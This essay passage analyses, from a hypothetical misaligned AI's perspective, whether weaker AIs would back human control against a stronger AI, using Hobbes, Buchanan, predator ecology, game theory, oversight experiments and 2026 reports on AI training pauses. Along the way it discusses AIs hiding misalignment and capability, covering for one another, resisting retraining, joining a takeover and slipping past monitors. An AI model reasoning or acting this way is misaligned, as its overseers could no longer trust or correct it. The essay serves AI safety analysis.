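Hobbes's argument fails when the strongest party has no reason to consent, but the economist James Buchanan suggested a possible reason in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). Without law, each party divides its effort between producing goods, taking them from others and defending its own. The parties adjust until none can do better by changing its own division alone. Buchanan calls the result the natural distribution. It may be very unequal, but even the strong spend effort on attack and defence that they could put into production. Both sides may therefore gain by agreeing to disarm, on terms that reflect what each would get without an agreement.

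The earlier contest, in which A starts with 80 units of resources and C with 20, shows how much both could gain by disarming. When m, the measure of how decisive superiority is, equals 3, fighting leaves A with about 39 units and C with about 10, and uses up the other 51. If both disarmed and kept what they started with, each would be about twice as well off. A therefore has a good reason to agree to this, even though it is much stronger.

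When m is 1, fighting leaves A with about 31 units and C with about 25. C would reject an agreement that only gave it back its original 20 units, so A would have to offer it at least 5 more. A would still have up to 75, far more than it would get by fighting. Buchanan allows for such transfers before the parties disarm.

Neither bargain would last without enforcement. Once C had disarmed, A could easily seize its resources, and C would know this before it signed. Buchanan therefore has a state outside the bargain enforce the agreement, like a referee in a game. If humans could do this job, A would have its own reason to let them, since they would make possible an agreement that spared it a fight.

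A has less reason to accept a truce as its lead grows. If A could disable C with almost no effort, a truce would spare it very little. Buchanan recognises that when the differences are large enough, the strong may eliminate the weak. The strong may also let the weak keep working and take everything beyond what the weak need to survive. An agreement made from that starting point could resemble a slave contract, in which the weak produce goods for the strong and keep slightly more than bare subsistence. C might keep running its archive under such a contract, but only on hardware that A had no better use for.

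Buchanan also warns that an agreement becomes unstable if the parties' relative strength changes, because those who have become stronger will want better terms. Such changes may take generations among people, but an AI developer can release a much more capable successor within months. C therefore couldn't rely for long on a bargain that matched A's strength at the time they made it.

Weaker parties might hope to protect themselves by pooling their resources without a sovereign. Smith, Skarbek and Wilson tested whether this works among people in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*. They started from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which describes how people without a government might form associations to protect themselves. Each participant received a commodity that they could use to earn money, plunder others or guard against plunder. Participants could form groups and pool what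 they had in the main treatment, but not in a comparison treatment.

Smith and colleagues found that forming groups did not increase cooperation and may have made conflict more likely. This fits Hobbes's view that small alliances bring little security, and it counts against the idea that B and C could replace human protection just by forming an alliance. But the study only compared people who could form groups with people who could not, so it doesn't show that a sovereign would have kept the peace. Researchers have also begun to simulate Hobbesian societies with language models instead of people.

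### Humans in the sovereign's place

Humans now stand over AI systems much like a sovereign. But they differ from Hobbes's sovereign, and from an ideal judge, in ways that could weaken C's reason to want human control to last.

Humans are not neutral in disputes between AIs. Hobbes argues that people in a dispute will stay at war unless they submit to a third party's judgement, and that nobody has to trust a judge who gains more if one side wins. A neutral referee is a third party who has no stake in the outcome and can enforce the decision. Humans want hardware and electricity for their own purposes, so they have a stake in every dispute over them. They may also favour one AI over another. For example, A's developer could earn far more from A than the library pays for C's servers, and might buy the servers for A without any takeover.

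This limits the argument but does not defeat it. Hobbes assumes that rulers usually put their private interest first rather than acting neutrally, and he prefers monarchy partly because he thinks a king's private interest coincides with the public interest. For the argument to hold, C needs only to keep more under biased human control than it would get from A. If the bias became so strong that people gave A everything C had, C would lose nothing further when human control ended.

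The AIs also did not authorise human control. Hobbes allows that a sovereign can gain power by conquest, when the defeated promise obedience in return for their lives, and he gives such a ruler the same rights as one the people have chosen. But the defeated are obliged to obey only if the conqueror trusts them with their physical freedom. Captives in chains have no obligation, and they may justly escape or kill their captor. An AI that people constantly monitor and can switch off at any time is closer to the captive than to the trusted subject.

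Because C has not consented, no Hobbesian argument can show that it has a duty to support human control. C's self-interest is unchanged, since a captive can still prefer the present captor to a worse one. But people can rely on C's support only while it serves C's goal, and they have no promise from C to appeal to when it doesn't.

Hobbes also holds that nobody is bound to accuse themselves without an assurance of pardon, and that people who each expect to die for an earlier crime may join together to defend their lives. This is close to the common-obstacle argument. If engineers retrain every misaligned AI they find, then A, B and C all have a reason to hide their misalignment and cover for one another. But Hobbes adds that rebels who are offered a pardon can no longer plead self-defence. The payment that Redwood Research proposed for its fictional model CoCo-Q would serve a similar purpose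 by making it worthwhile for the model to reveal its misalignment. C would still have to believe the offer, and Hobbes's sovereign makes no covenant with its subjects, so they could not accuse it of breaking one.

The most serious difference is that humans may become weaker than one of the systems they control. Hobbes's sovereign commands the combined strength of its subjects, so no single subject should be able to defeat it. Human control over A depends on things like ownership of data centres, the work of engineers and the help of other AI systems, and A might become strong enough to overcome all of these. If people can no longer restrain the most capable systems, which is an empirical question, the argument fails, because C would be supporting humans who could not protect it.

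C's own help might make the humans strong enough to resist A. Hobbes holds that when the defence of the commonwealth needs everyone who can bear arms, everyone is obliged to fight, since otherwise there was no point in founding it. C has no such obligation, but it may have a similar reason to help while A is stronger than the humans alone and weaker than the humans and C together. But if C expects A to become stronger than the two combined within a year, it might do better to offer A its help now, while that help is still useful to A.

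## What happens to small prey when the top predator is removed

Lions may keep down the number of foxes, a possibility Locke did not consider in his remark about the two animals. A small animal could then be safer with lions around if lions seldom eat it and foxes often do. Ecologists call middle-sized predators mesopredators. When the loss of a top predator lets them multiply or spread, ecologists call this mesopredator release, and smaller prey often decline as a result.

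In the AI analogy, humans are the top predator, the strongest AI (A) is the mesopredator, and a weaker AI (C) is the small prey. Ending human control would release A, and C would suffer. Mesopredator release therefore illustrates the argument's second premise, that without human control, the strongest AI would dominate the weaker ones.

### Coyotes, cats and birds in San Diego

The term comes from research in San Diego, where roads and housing had cut the native scrub into isolated canyons. In *Reconstructed Dynamics of Rapid Extinctions of Chaparral-Requiring Birds in Urban Habitat Islands*, Soulé, Bolger and colleagues (1988) surveyed 37 canyons for eight bird species that breed only in scrub. They expected coyotes to help the birds, because coyotes mostly eat rabbits and rodents, sometimes eat foxes and cats, and usually eat few birds, so they gave their best predator score to canyons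 that had coyotes but no grey foxes.

The area of scrub and the time since a canyon became isolated together explained 86 per cent of the variation in the number of bird species. Adding the predator score raised this to just 88 per cent. Only five canyons had the best score, and all five had become isolated within the previous 20 years, so they might have kept most of their birds anyway.

Crooks and Soulé (1999), in *Mesopredator release and avifaunal extinctions in a fragmented system*, returned to 28 of the canyons with a better method. They set up stations every 250 metres to record animal tracks, and checked them on five consecutive days in each season for a year. The index of activity by foxes, cats, raccoons, skunks and opossums averaged 1.17 in canyons where coyotes never appeared and 0.52 where they appeared at least once. Canyons with coyotes also had more bird species. Canyon area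 and age alone explained about 74 per cent of the variation in bird species, and adding whether coyotes were present raised this to about 89 per cent.

This comparison can't rule out that coyotes prefer canyons that suit birds. But in 13 canyons where coyotes came and went, the smaller predators were more active in the seasons when the coyotes were away.

Cats probably did much of the damage. Their owners feed them, so they can keep hunting even when few birds are left. Crooks and Soulé estimate that about 35 hunting cats live around a canyon bordered by 100 homes, and that these cats bring home about 525 birds a year. Some bird species had no more than ten individuals in a small or medium-sized canyon. Coyotes killed a quarter of the radio-collared cats, but they may have protected the birds even more by worrying cat owners. When owners thought coyotes were around, 46 per cent of them restricted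 their cats' time outdoors.

Fear of a top predator can protect small prey even when the predator kills nothing. Suraci, Clinchy and colleagues (2016), in *Fear of large carnivores causes a trophic cascade*, played recordings of large carnivores to wild raccoons for a month at a time. The raccoons foraged less, which benefited the animals they eat. Human control could protect C in the same way if A leaves the archive alone because it expects people to shut it down otherwise. That protection would end if A stopped expecting a shutdown, even if people could still carry one out.

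### How often the effect occurs

The same pattern appears on a much larger scale. Since the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, all seven of North America's top land predators have lost territory, on average 42 per cent of it. About 60 per cent of the smaller predators have gained territory, and the coyote's range has grown by 40 per cent. But the people who killed the wolves also built farms and towns, where smaller predators find crops, rubbish and pet food. So the range maps alone can't show how much the loss of top predators contributed to the spread of smaller ones.

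Reviews of individual studies give the theory weaker support. *Identifying mesopredator release in multi-predator systems* (Jachowski, Butler and colleagues, 2020) screened 2,687 articles and found 38 relevant studies of North American land mammals. In 46 per cent of these, the evidence for mesopredator release was mixed or absent. Waggershuser also notes that research on the wider effects of conflict between predators relies heavily on North American cases involving coyotes.

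*Understanding mesopredator responses to changes in apex predator populations in Europe* (van Schaik, van Kuijk and Sterck, 2024) examined 47 studies covering 38 pairings of a top predator with a mesopredator. Only ten pairings mostly fitted the theory, and in 17 the mesopredator responded in the opposite way at least once. The theory fitted better when the mesopredator lived mainly by hunting and when the two animals differed moderately or greatly in size. If something similar held for AI, people would restrain A reliably only while they were well ahead of it.

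Top predators can also help smaller ones by leaving carcasses for them to eat. In *Wolf risk fails to inspire fear in two mesocarnivores suggesting facilitation prevails*, Diserens, Churski and colleagues (2022) found that raccoon dogs in Poland's Białowieża Forest ate more from experimental food trays in places where they were more likely to meet wolves. The weaker AI, A, also depends on people to supply its electricity and repair its hardware, so the end of human control might weaken A as well as free it.

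Top predators are sometimes too scarce to have much effect. Krofel (2017) suggests that wolves may suppress jackals less where people kill many wolves or where wolves are few. People who could monitor only a few of A's copies might likewise do little to restrain it.

Most studies of mesopredator release compare places that already differ in other ways. In *Terrestrial mesopredators did not increase after top-predator removal*, Castle, Smith and colleagues (2021) followed the removal of dingoes from two fenced areas in Australia over four to five years. At the first site, Morven, landholders reported removing 354 dingoes in the year after they completed the fence, and dingoes soon became undetectable. Foxes, feral cats and goannas (large lizards) did not increase there relative to the land outside. At the second site, dingoes declined more slowly inside the fence than outside, so only Morven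 properly tests mesopredator release.

Castle and colleagues conclude that predators may harm each other locally without affecting the size of whole populations. But landholders at Morven also laid poison baits, and Australian control programmes often target foxes and cats along with dingoes. Poison may therefore have kept the number of smaller predators low after the dingoes were gone. A smaller experiment supports the theory. *Small but Powerful* reports that stream enclosures without barbels, a type of fish, contained more small predatory invertebrates than enclosures with them.

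Effects can also take time to appear. In Utrecht University's *More wolves does not necessarily equal fewer foxes or badgers*, van Schaik explains that when top predators become more common, smaller predators may at first only change their behaviour, then decline later if this does not protect them. If A left C alone for a few months after human control ended, C could infer little from this about its long-term prospects.

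Losing a top predator makes little difference to a mesopredator whose numbers depend mainly on food. Ecologists also expect a weaker effect where many predator species live together, since the remaining predators still limit one another. C would therefore have less to fear from the end of human control if a shortage of hardware limited A, or if B and other AI systems could still restrain A.

### When the top predator also eats the prey

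In San Diego, coyotes could protect birds while barely harming them because they ate so few. On many islands, cats eat rats and seabirds, and the rats eat seabirds too. Removing the cats saves some birds but exposes others to more rats, so the birds are worse off only if the additional rats kill more of them than the cats did.

C is closer to the seabirds, because its protectors may retrain it or shut it down. So mesopredator release alone can't support the fourth premise, that a weaker AI ends up with more under human control than without it.

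A closer parallel is the human shield, in which an animal stays near people because its predators avoid them. Berger (2007), in *Fear, human shields and the redistribution of prey and predators*, followed 18 to 25 marked female moose each year from 1995 to 2004 in and around Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming. Brown bears had returned to the area after about 60 years away. They cause up to 90 per cent of deaths among newborn moose, but they usually stay more than about 500 metres from roads.

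In areas with bears, moose mothers gave birth an average of 122 metres closer to a paved road each year. Females without newborn calves did not move closer, and neither did mothers in areas without bears, so it is unlikely that something else about the roads attracted the moose. Berger bases the claim of protection on the movements of mothers and bears, not on a comparison of how many calves survived.

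Moose elsewhere usually avoid roads. *Temporal variations in female moose responses to roads and logging* reports that females in an area without wolves avoided roads year-round. C might also prefer no inspectors nearby, but tolerate them if they kept A away.

In Live Science's *Moose Elude Predators with Help from Humans*, Berger says that the people on the roads protected moose "without trying to". The news site Trend quotes him explaining that predators avoid people because people tend to treat predators less kindly than prey. People who restrain A could similarly protect C without knowing C's goal.

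Bears never disappeared from Alaska and the northern Rockies. They do not avoid roads there, and moose show no tendency to give birth near roads. Berger expects the advantage of roadsides in Grand Teton to fade if bears there come to behave the same way.

### When people kill the animals they shelter

Moose in the park were fairly safe from people because hunting was illegal there. Calves seem to have behaved differently outside the park, where people legally hunted moose. When Berger's team tranquillised mothers, the calves stayed beside them in 97 per cent of cases inside the park but only 25 per cent outside it.

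Prugh, Cunningham and colleagues (2023), in *Fear of large carnivores amplifies human-caused mortality for mesopredators*, studied a place where people were much more dangerous. They tracked 35 coyotes, 37 bobcats, 22 wolves and 60 cougars in two areas of northern Washington, each about 5,000 square kilometres. The wolves and cougars strongly avoided places with many farms, roads, houses and other signs of people. Where wolves and cougars lived, coyotes and bobcats preferred places with about twice as much human influence as they preferred elsewhere.

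Moving towards people did not make the coyotes and bobcats safe. People killed 25 of the 72, while large carnivores killed at most eight.

| Animal | Risk from people | Risk from large carnivores |
|---|---|---|
| Coyote | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Bobcat | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Coyotes avoided wolves more than they avoided cougars or people, yet wolves killed none of the coyotes in the study. Prugh and colleagues suggest that animals may be poor at judging the danger from modern hunters, who can shoot from far away or set a trap and leave. The food coyotes and bobcats find near people may also make up for some of the risk.

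The animals may still have chosen well despite these figures. Wolves may have killed no coyotes because the coyotes avoided them so well, and we do not know how many would have died if they had stayed in wolf territory. Similarly, C may learn how often people retrain AI systems, but it can't observe what A would do to it without human control. Still, the study gives us reason not to assume that C would be right to fear A more than people.

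### Where the comparison breaks down

Animals can't negotiate as AI systems might. A bird can't report a cat to a coyote, and the cat can't offer to spare the bird in return for help against the coyote. We can therefore learn little from ecology about two premises: that no other arrangement would serve the weaker AI better than human control, and that the weaker AI's support decides whether human control lasts.

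Coyotes protect birds by hunting cats for food, so the protection doesn't depend on a promise. Much of the protection that C gets from people is similar, because people have their own reasons to restrain A and would do so even if C did not exist. But C would need a promise from people if it wanted to reveal its goal without being retrained.

Moose can also learn from experience. Berger cites earlier research in which mothers chose a new birthplace the year after a bear killed their calf, but not when the calf survived. C might have to judge the danger beforehand, because a takeover by A could destroy the archive and leave C no chance to learn from it.

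A top predator, like Hobbes's sovereign, is usually stronger than those it restrains, and a cat does not grow into something that can overpower a coyote. Mesopredator release therefore can't support the third premise, that human control holds the strongest AI back, because the top predator in these cases is already strong enough to restrain the others.

The human shield is a partial exception. An unarmed person is weaker than a bear, but weapons, vehicles and cooperation made people dangerous to bears. People may also be able to control an AI more capable than any one of them. But A might gain control of the computers people would use to shut it down, whereas bears cannot take over people's rifles.

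## Whether humans can hold back the strongest AI

The whole argument depends on the third premise, that human control holds the strongest AI back. If it is false, C would risk retraining and get no protection.

This premise could be true now and false later. C wants its archive to grow forever, so it has to consider how long people can restrain A. If A has a 5 per cent chance of escaping human control each year, that control has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years, but only about an 8 per cent chance of lasting fifty. A system whose goal concerned only the next two years would have about a 90 per cent chance of keeping the same protection for that whole period.

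C also has to act on beliefs that may be wrong. It may underrate the humans and join A in a takeover that fails, or overrate them, report A and lose everything when human control ends. A may make the second mistake more likely by hiding its strength. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses game theory to study relations between people and much more capable AIs. In one of its models, people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. Suppose that being allowed to continue is worth 100 units to such an AI, and that tests expose concealment 70 per cent of the time. The AI then gains by hiding its capability if hiding itself reduces its payoff by less than 30 units.

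If highly capable AIs are also fairly rare, all of them, including the aligned ones, hide their capability in equilibrium. Neither the engineers nor C would then learn much from test results about how far ahead A was.

### When the weaker AI's support matters

Suppose C knows exactly how strong everyone is. Its support then changes the outcome only if humans can restrain A with C's help but not without it. If humans can restrain A by themselves, they don't need C. If they can't restrain A even with C's help, C gains nothing by helping and risks A's revenge.

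Suppose the humans have a strength of 6, A has 8 and C has 3. Assume that allies add their strengths and that the stronger side always wins. Alone, the humans lose to A by 6 to 8, but with C's help they win by 9 to 8. They would win without C if A's strength were below 6, and lose even with C if it were above 9.

However, C could also join A. If A's strength is 5, the humans can defeat it alone, but A and C together have a strength of 8 and can defeat the humans. C's choice of side therefore decides the outcome whenever A's strength is between 3 and 9. While A is below 6, the humans are stronger than A and only need C to stay out of the fight, but once A is above 6, they need C to defend them.

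The period in which people need C's active help could be short, since it lasts only while A's strength grows by half, from 6 to 9. If nobody else's strength changes, this takes a little over two years if A grows by 20 per cent a year, and seven months if A doubles in strength every year. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. If A's strength also grew at twice the rate, the period would be half as long. But people could become stronger too, for example by using other AI systems that they trust.

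The stronger side doesn't always win a real conflict, so C's help may change the odds without deciding the outcome. The table gives the chance that human control holds, using the ratio form of contest from earlier with m = 3.

| A's strength | Humans alone | Humans with C |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88.9% | 96.4% |
| 8 | 29.7% | 58.7% |
| 20 | 2.6% | 8.4% |

C's help adds about 29 percentage points when A's strength is 8, but less than 8 points in the other two rows. C therefore has the most reason to defend human control when the two sides are fairly close in strength.

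The number of weaker AIs also matters. Suppose three AIs with a strength of 1 each replace C. The humans need all three to beat A, so each is pivotal. If there are five such AIs, the humans need only three of them, and each might leave the work to the others. If they all do this, A wins, even though the humans and the five AIs would have been stronger together.

The strengths of allies may not simply add together. C might know where A keeps its copies, and telling people could help them far more than adding C's strength of 3 to theirs. A warning might even let them shut A down before any fight began. But people have good reason not to trust a misaligned AI. If they had to use 1.5 of their 6 units of strength to watch C and check its reports, the alliance would have only 7.5 and would lose to A.

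### Why human leverage may shrink

Mohseni's main model shows how people could lose their power over A without a fight. In it, humans and an AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources. An AI that cares nothing for people leaves them a share either because it needs something they supply, such as labour or chips, or because they could damage it if bargaining fails.

Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help, and γ the fraction of its maximum output that people could destroy in a conflict. As long as γ is no greater than θ, the AI will leave humans less than 1 − θ + γ of the resources. For example, if θ is 0.7 and γ is 0.1, the limit is 0.4. Once the AI can do everything without people, θ equals 1 and the limit is γ.

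The remaining share can then shrink even if people do not become weaker. Suppose they can always destroy 10 units of the AI's output. When the AI can produce 100 units, γ is 0.1. When it can produce 1,000 units, γ is 0.01. If people need 5 per cent of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI, they can bargain for this in the first case but not in the second.

Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that human leverage shrinks as AI becomes more capable. AI might keep needing people if new kinds of human work kept appearing. The damage people could do might also grow as fast as AI output. He therefore recommends tracking both how capable AI systems are and how much of what they need still comes from people.

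If A can buy chips from several competing suppliers, none of them can demand much in return. A group that jointly controlled the supply could demand more, but it might use that power only for its own benefit. C would then have to rely on that group wanting to protect it.

The model does not include a weaker AI, but it suggests a further danger for C. If A will leave at most 10 per cent of the resources to everyone else, and people need 8 per cent, they can insist on at most 2 per cent for C. As people's leverage falls, they would probably give up C's servers before their own food and electricity. C could therefore lose its protection while people could still protect themselves.

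The economist Robin Hanson, whose view Mohseni discusses, proposes that humans and AIs could live under laws that all of them accept. Mohseni replies that if law still binds AI after humans have lost their leverage, something else must be enforcing it. The enforcer could be another AI, whose attitude to humans would then matter, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which would be a form of alignment. C would also depend on the enforcer, much as Hobbes's subjects depended on their sovereign's ability to protect them. A rule against seizing C's servers protects C only if the enforcer is stronger than A and willing to act for C.

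### When AIs monitor other AIs

People already use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and may come to depend on them for most monitoring. Mohseni's paper also covers the case where the monitors may be misaligned too. In its model, each variant in a population of AIs grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned variant leaves a share x of its resources to humans, while a misaligned one leaves nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources, so its expected loss is σq.

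Misaligned variants spread if their expected loss from sanctions, σq, is less than x, the amount aligned variants give away. If σq is greater than x, misaligned variants die out as long as they are rare. But when the monitors come from the same population, monitoring gets worse as misaligned variants spread. Once a fraction z of the population is misaligned, the expected loss falls to σq(1 − z), so misaligned variants take over if their share rises above 1 − x/(σq).

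Suppose aligned variants leave humans a fifth of their resources, so x = 0.2, and σq = 0.5 when all the monitors are aligned. The tipping point is then a misaligned share of 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. If half the population is misaligned, the expected loss is 0.25, which is more than 0.2, so the misaligned variants decline. If 70 per cent is misaligned, the expected loss is 0.15 and the misaligned variants take over. The tipping point also depends heavily on how good the monitoring is, and would drop from 0.6 to 0.2 if σq fell from 0.5 to 0.25.

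The formula assumes that misaligned monitors never catch anyone, but C might report A out of self-interest. If misaligned monitors caught others a quarter as often as aligned ones, the tipping point in the example would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. If they caught others more than two-fifths as often, there would be no tipping point, and misaligned variants would decline however common they were. Weaker AIs that feared stronger ones could therefore help preserve human control even if few aligned monitors were left.

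This depends on the AIs having different goals. Copies and variants of one model may have much the same goals, so they have less reason to report one another than C has to report A. C is also misaligned, and the sanctions that restrain A could remove C. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population of AIs they watch, which would help with the problem of shared goals but not with the risk that sanctions pose to C.

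Monitoring may also become less effective as the capability gap widens. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one side acts as an overseer and the other tries to defeat it. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points below its opponent should win about one game in eleven.

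Engels and colleagues used the results to estimate how well oversight would work in stages. A trusted system first checks one that is somewhat stronger, which then checks a still stronger one, and so on. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each work 80 per cent of the time succeed together only about half the time. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated these success rates:

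| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find a hidden enemy within a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The rates fell further when the systems under oversight were stronger. The task mattered as well as the size of the gap. In the main debate test, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage over them. In the code game, greater ability helped the side hiding the flaw more than the side looking for it. People could therefore improve their chances by giving A work that is easy to check.

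These games differ greatly from a real conflict with A. The escapes were role-play, the hidden flaws were simpler than those in real attacks, and the models are now well behind the most capable ones. An overseer may also get more than one chance to notice a takeover attempt. If A needs 20 steps to take over, and C has an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing each one, C has about an 88 per cent chance of noticing at least one. If A needs only one step, C will probably miss it.

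### What developers stopped in 2026

In 2026, leading AI companies showed that they could halt some of their most advanced work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The pause, announced in August, followed a cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents on the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

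OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to the agents' conduct on government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) links it to a research model that had gained limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed both training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, so it had stopped using existing systems as well as delaying future ones.

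This is the most direct evidence that people can stop a system like A. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped work on its own computers despite what it called a real competitive cost. But that does not show that it could stop a system that resisted or had copies elsewhere. The pauses also came after the harm or the breach. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Stopping A eventually isn't enough for C, because A might already have destroyed the archive.

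OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents test its defences, and it fixed flaws they found. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the weaknesses affecting safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified this. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If OpenAI is right, support from AI systems could become decisive well before any open conflict, and much would depend on whether the defending models were aligned.

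Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that it put off the first main stage of training its next model, pretraining, by at least six weeks. He says that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident prompted it. UNN reports that Anthropic has also held back the public release of new frontier models.

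Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes this as an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. Either rule would slow A's growth a little and give people more time to restrain it, with or without C's help.

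But slowing one company may not hold back the strongest AI for long. Amodei writes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If A's developer paused for long enough, a rival's system could become the strongest, and C would need protection from that system as well.

Outsiders also have trouble telling how much a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that they never saw Anthropic's original start date and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. The article still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. If C had only public statements to go on, it would have the same trouble judging how firmly people were restraining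 A.

Governments had done less to restrain these companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to one Anthropic had already taken, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Evaluators might discover that A was dangerous, but the accord is voluntary and cannot force a company to stop A. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei considers self-regulation insufficient and wants regulators to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model. Without such a law, C's protection depends largely on whether A's developer is willing to give up some of its earnings from A.

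Even with one, people might not be able to restrain A for as long as C needs. Amodei believes that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that the right choices could make the risks very small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks countries would probably have to slow down together.

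OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. If every developer kept to such limits, the strongest AI might never become too strong for people to restrain.

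People could also give up control voluntarily. Lotz cites reporting that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Others strongly dispute this view, and Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. If people handed authority to A, C would lose the protection of human control without having had a chance to help defend it.

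## Humans as both protector and threat

Even if people can restrain A, they may be more dangerous to C than A is. Coyotes and bobcats moved towards people to avoid wolves, but people were more dangerous to them than the wolves were. So whether the fourth premise holds, and C keeps more with human control than without it, depends on how people treat misaligned AIs and on what C wants.

### What human control costs a misaligned AI

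The most obvious danger to C is that engineers will discover its goal and retrain it or shut it down. But the library may also replace C with a better system without anyone suspecting its goal. Suppose that each year C has a 10 per cent chance of discovery and, if it is not discovered, a 30 per cent chance of replacement. After three years, it has only about a 25 per cent chance of still running with its goal intact. Even if nobody ever discovered the goal, the chance would be only about 34 per cent.

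*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains why an AI's owner has little reason to be lenient. The law gives the owner all of the AI's time and everything it earns, so whatever C does for its own goal is a loss to the library. An AI that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. The owner also gets the benefit of shutting down a misaligned AI, while everyone shares the risk that it fights back. If it fought back, governments would almost certainly take the owner's side.

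Retraining could be worse for C than a shutdown. C would only stop working for the archive if engineers shut it down, but if they retrained it, a system with all of C's abilities would pursue a different goal and might delete half the archive to save money.

Even if nobody interferes with C, it can do only what people allow or fail to notice. The library's budget limits how fast the archive grows, and C has to put some of its effort into looking like an ordinary archive system.

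C could also suffer for what other AIs do. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein warns that political leaders may find AIs a convenient scapegoat, especially once AIs have displaced many workers. If A attacked a hospital, frightened voters might demand the shutdown of every similar system, possibly including C.

### How the cost depends on the goal

Suppose C wanted only to keep the existing archive complete and online. The library wants this too, so C would get nearly everything it wanted. It would also lose little if engineers replaced it, since the new system would probably look after the archive just as well.

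Other unintended goals could take just as little to satisfy. Training might produce an AI that wants high scores for its work. Developers could give it a high score after every task unless they caught it undermining their control, and they could do this without changing the system that customers use. The AI would then have little to gain from a takeover, but it might also put less effort into its work, since it would get its score anyway. If it also had a more ambitious goal, satisfying its desire for high scores would leave it free to concentrate on that goal.

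Suppose C mainly wants to keep its present goal. Retraining would then take away what C most wants, even if the archive flourished afterwards. People could cheaply store an unaltered copy of C, or occasionally run one on a computer with no outside connections. This would satisfy C if it only wanted its goal to survive, but not if it also wanted to act on that goal.

A third version of C wants the largest archive possible and would fill every computer on earth with it. People would never agree to anything close to that, so C would achieve very little of its aim under human control. Even a small chance of a large share under A could therefore be worth more to C.

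### A small secure share or a gamble

C's choice also depends on its attitude to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AIs to prefer small, likely gains to large, unlikely ones. Developers could then still pay an AI to cooperate if they had failed to give it the goals they intended.

A risk-neutral AI with a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe would refuse any offer of less than half the universe, even from people it trusted completely. Forethought compares this AI with one that values *w* dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w). The second AI values $100 at 0.63, $400 at 0.98, and no sum at more than 1.

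Suppose this second AI also has a 50 per cent chance of taking over, and gets nothing if it fails. It thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay what they offer. A takeover attempt is worth at most 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An offer of *x* dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which passes 0.5 when *x* is about $394. If the AI discounts future income by 10 per cent a year, that sum is equivalent to an income of roughly 10 cents a day.

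An offer of about $180 is enough if the AI's trust in people rises to 60 per cent, but no offer is large enough if it falls to 49 per cent. A strongly risk-averse AI therefore cares much more about its chance of getting something than about the amount.

The same reasoning applies to C's choice between the humans and A. Suppose C has a 50 per cent chance of keeping 100 servers under human control and a 10 per cent chance of getting 10,000 under A, and otherwise ends up with nothing. A risk-neutral C would prefer A, where it expects 1,000 servers rather than 50. But if C gets 90 per cent of the possible benefit from its first 100 servers, it would prefer human control, which is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, while A is worth at most 0.1.

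However, risk aversion can also turn C against the humans. If C thought A had a 60 per cent chance of leaving it 100 servers, siding with A would be worth 0.54 to C. To win C back, the humans would have to become more reliable, because even an offer of unlimited servers would be worth only 0.5 at the same level of trust.

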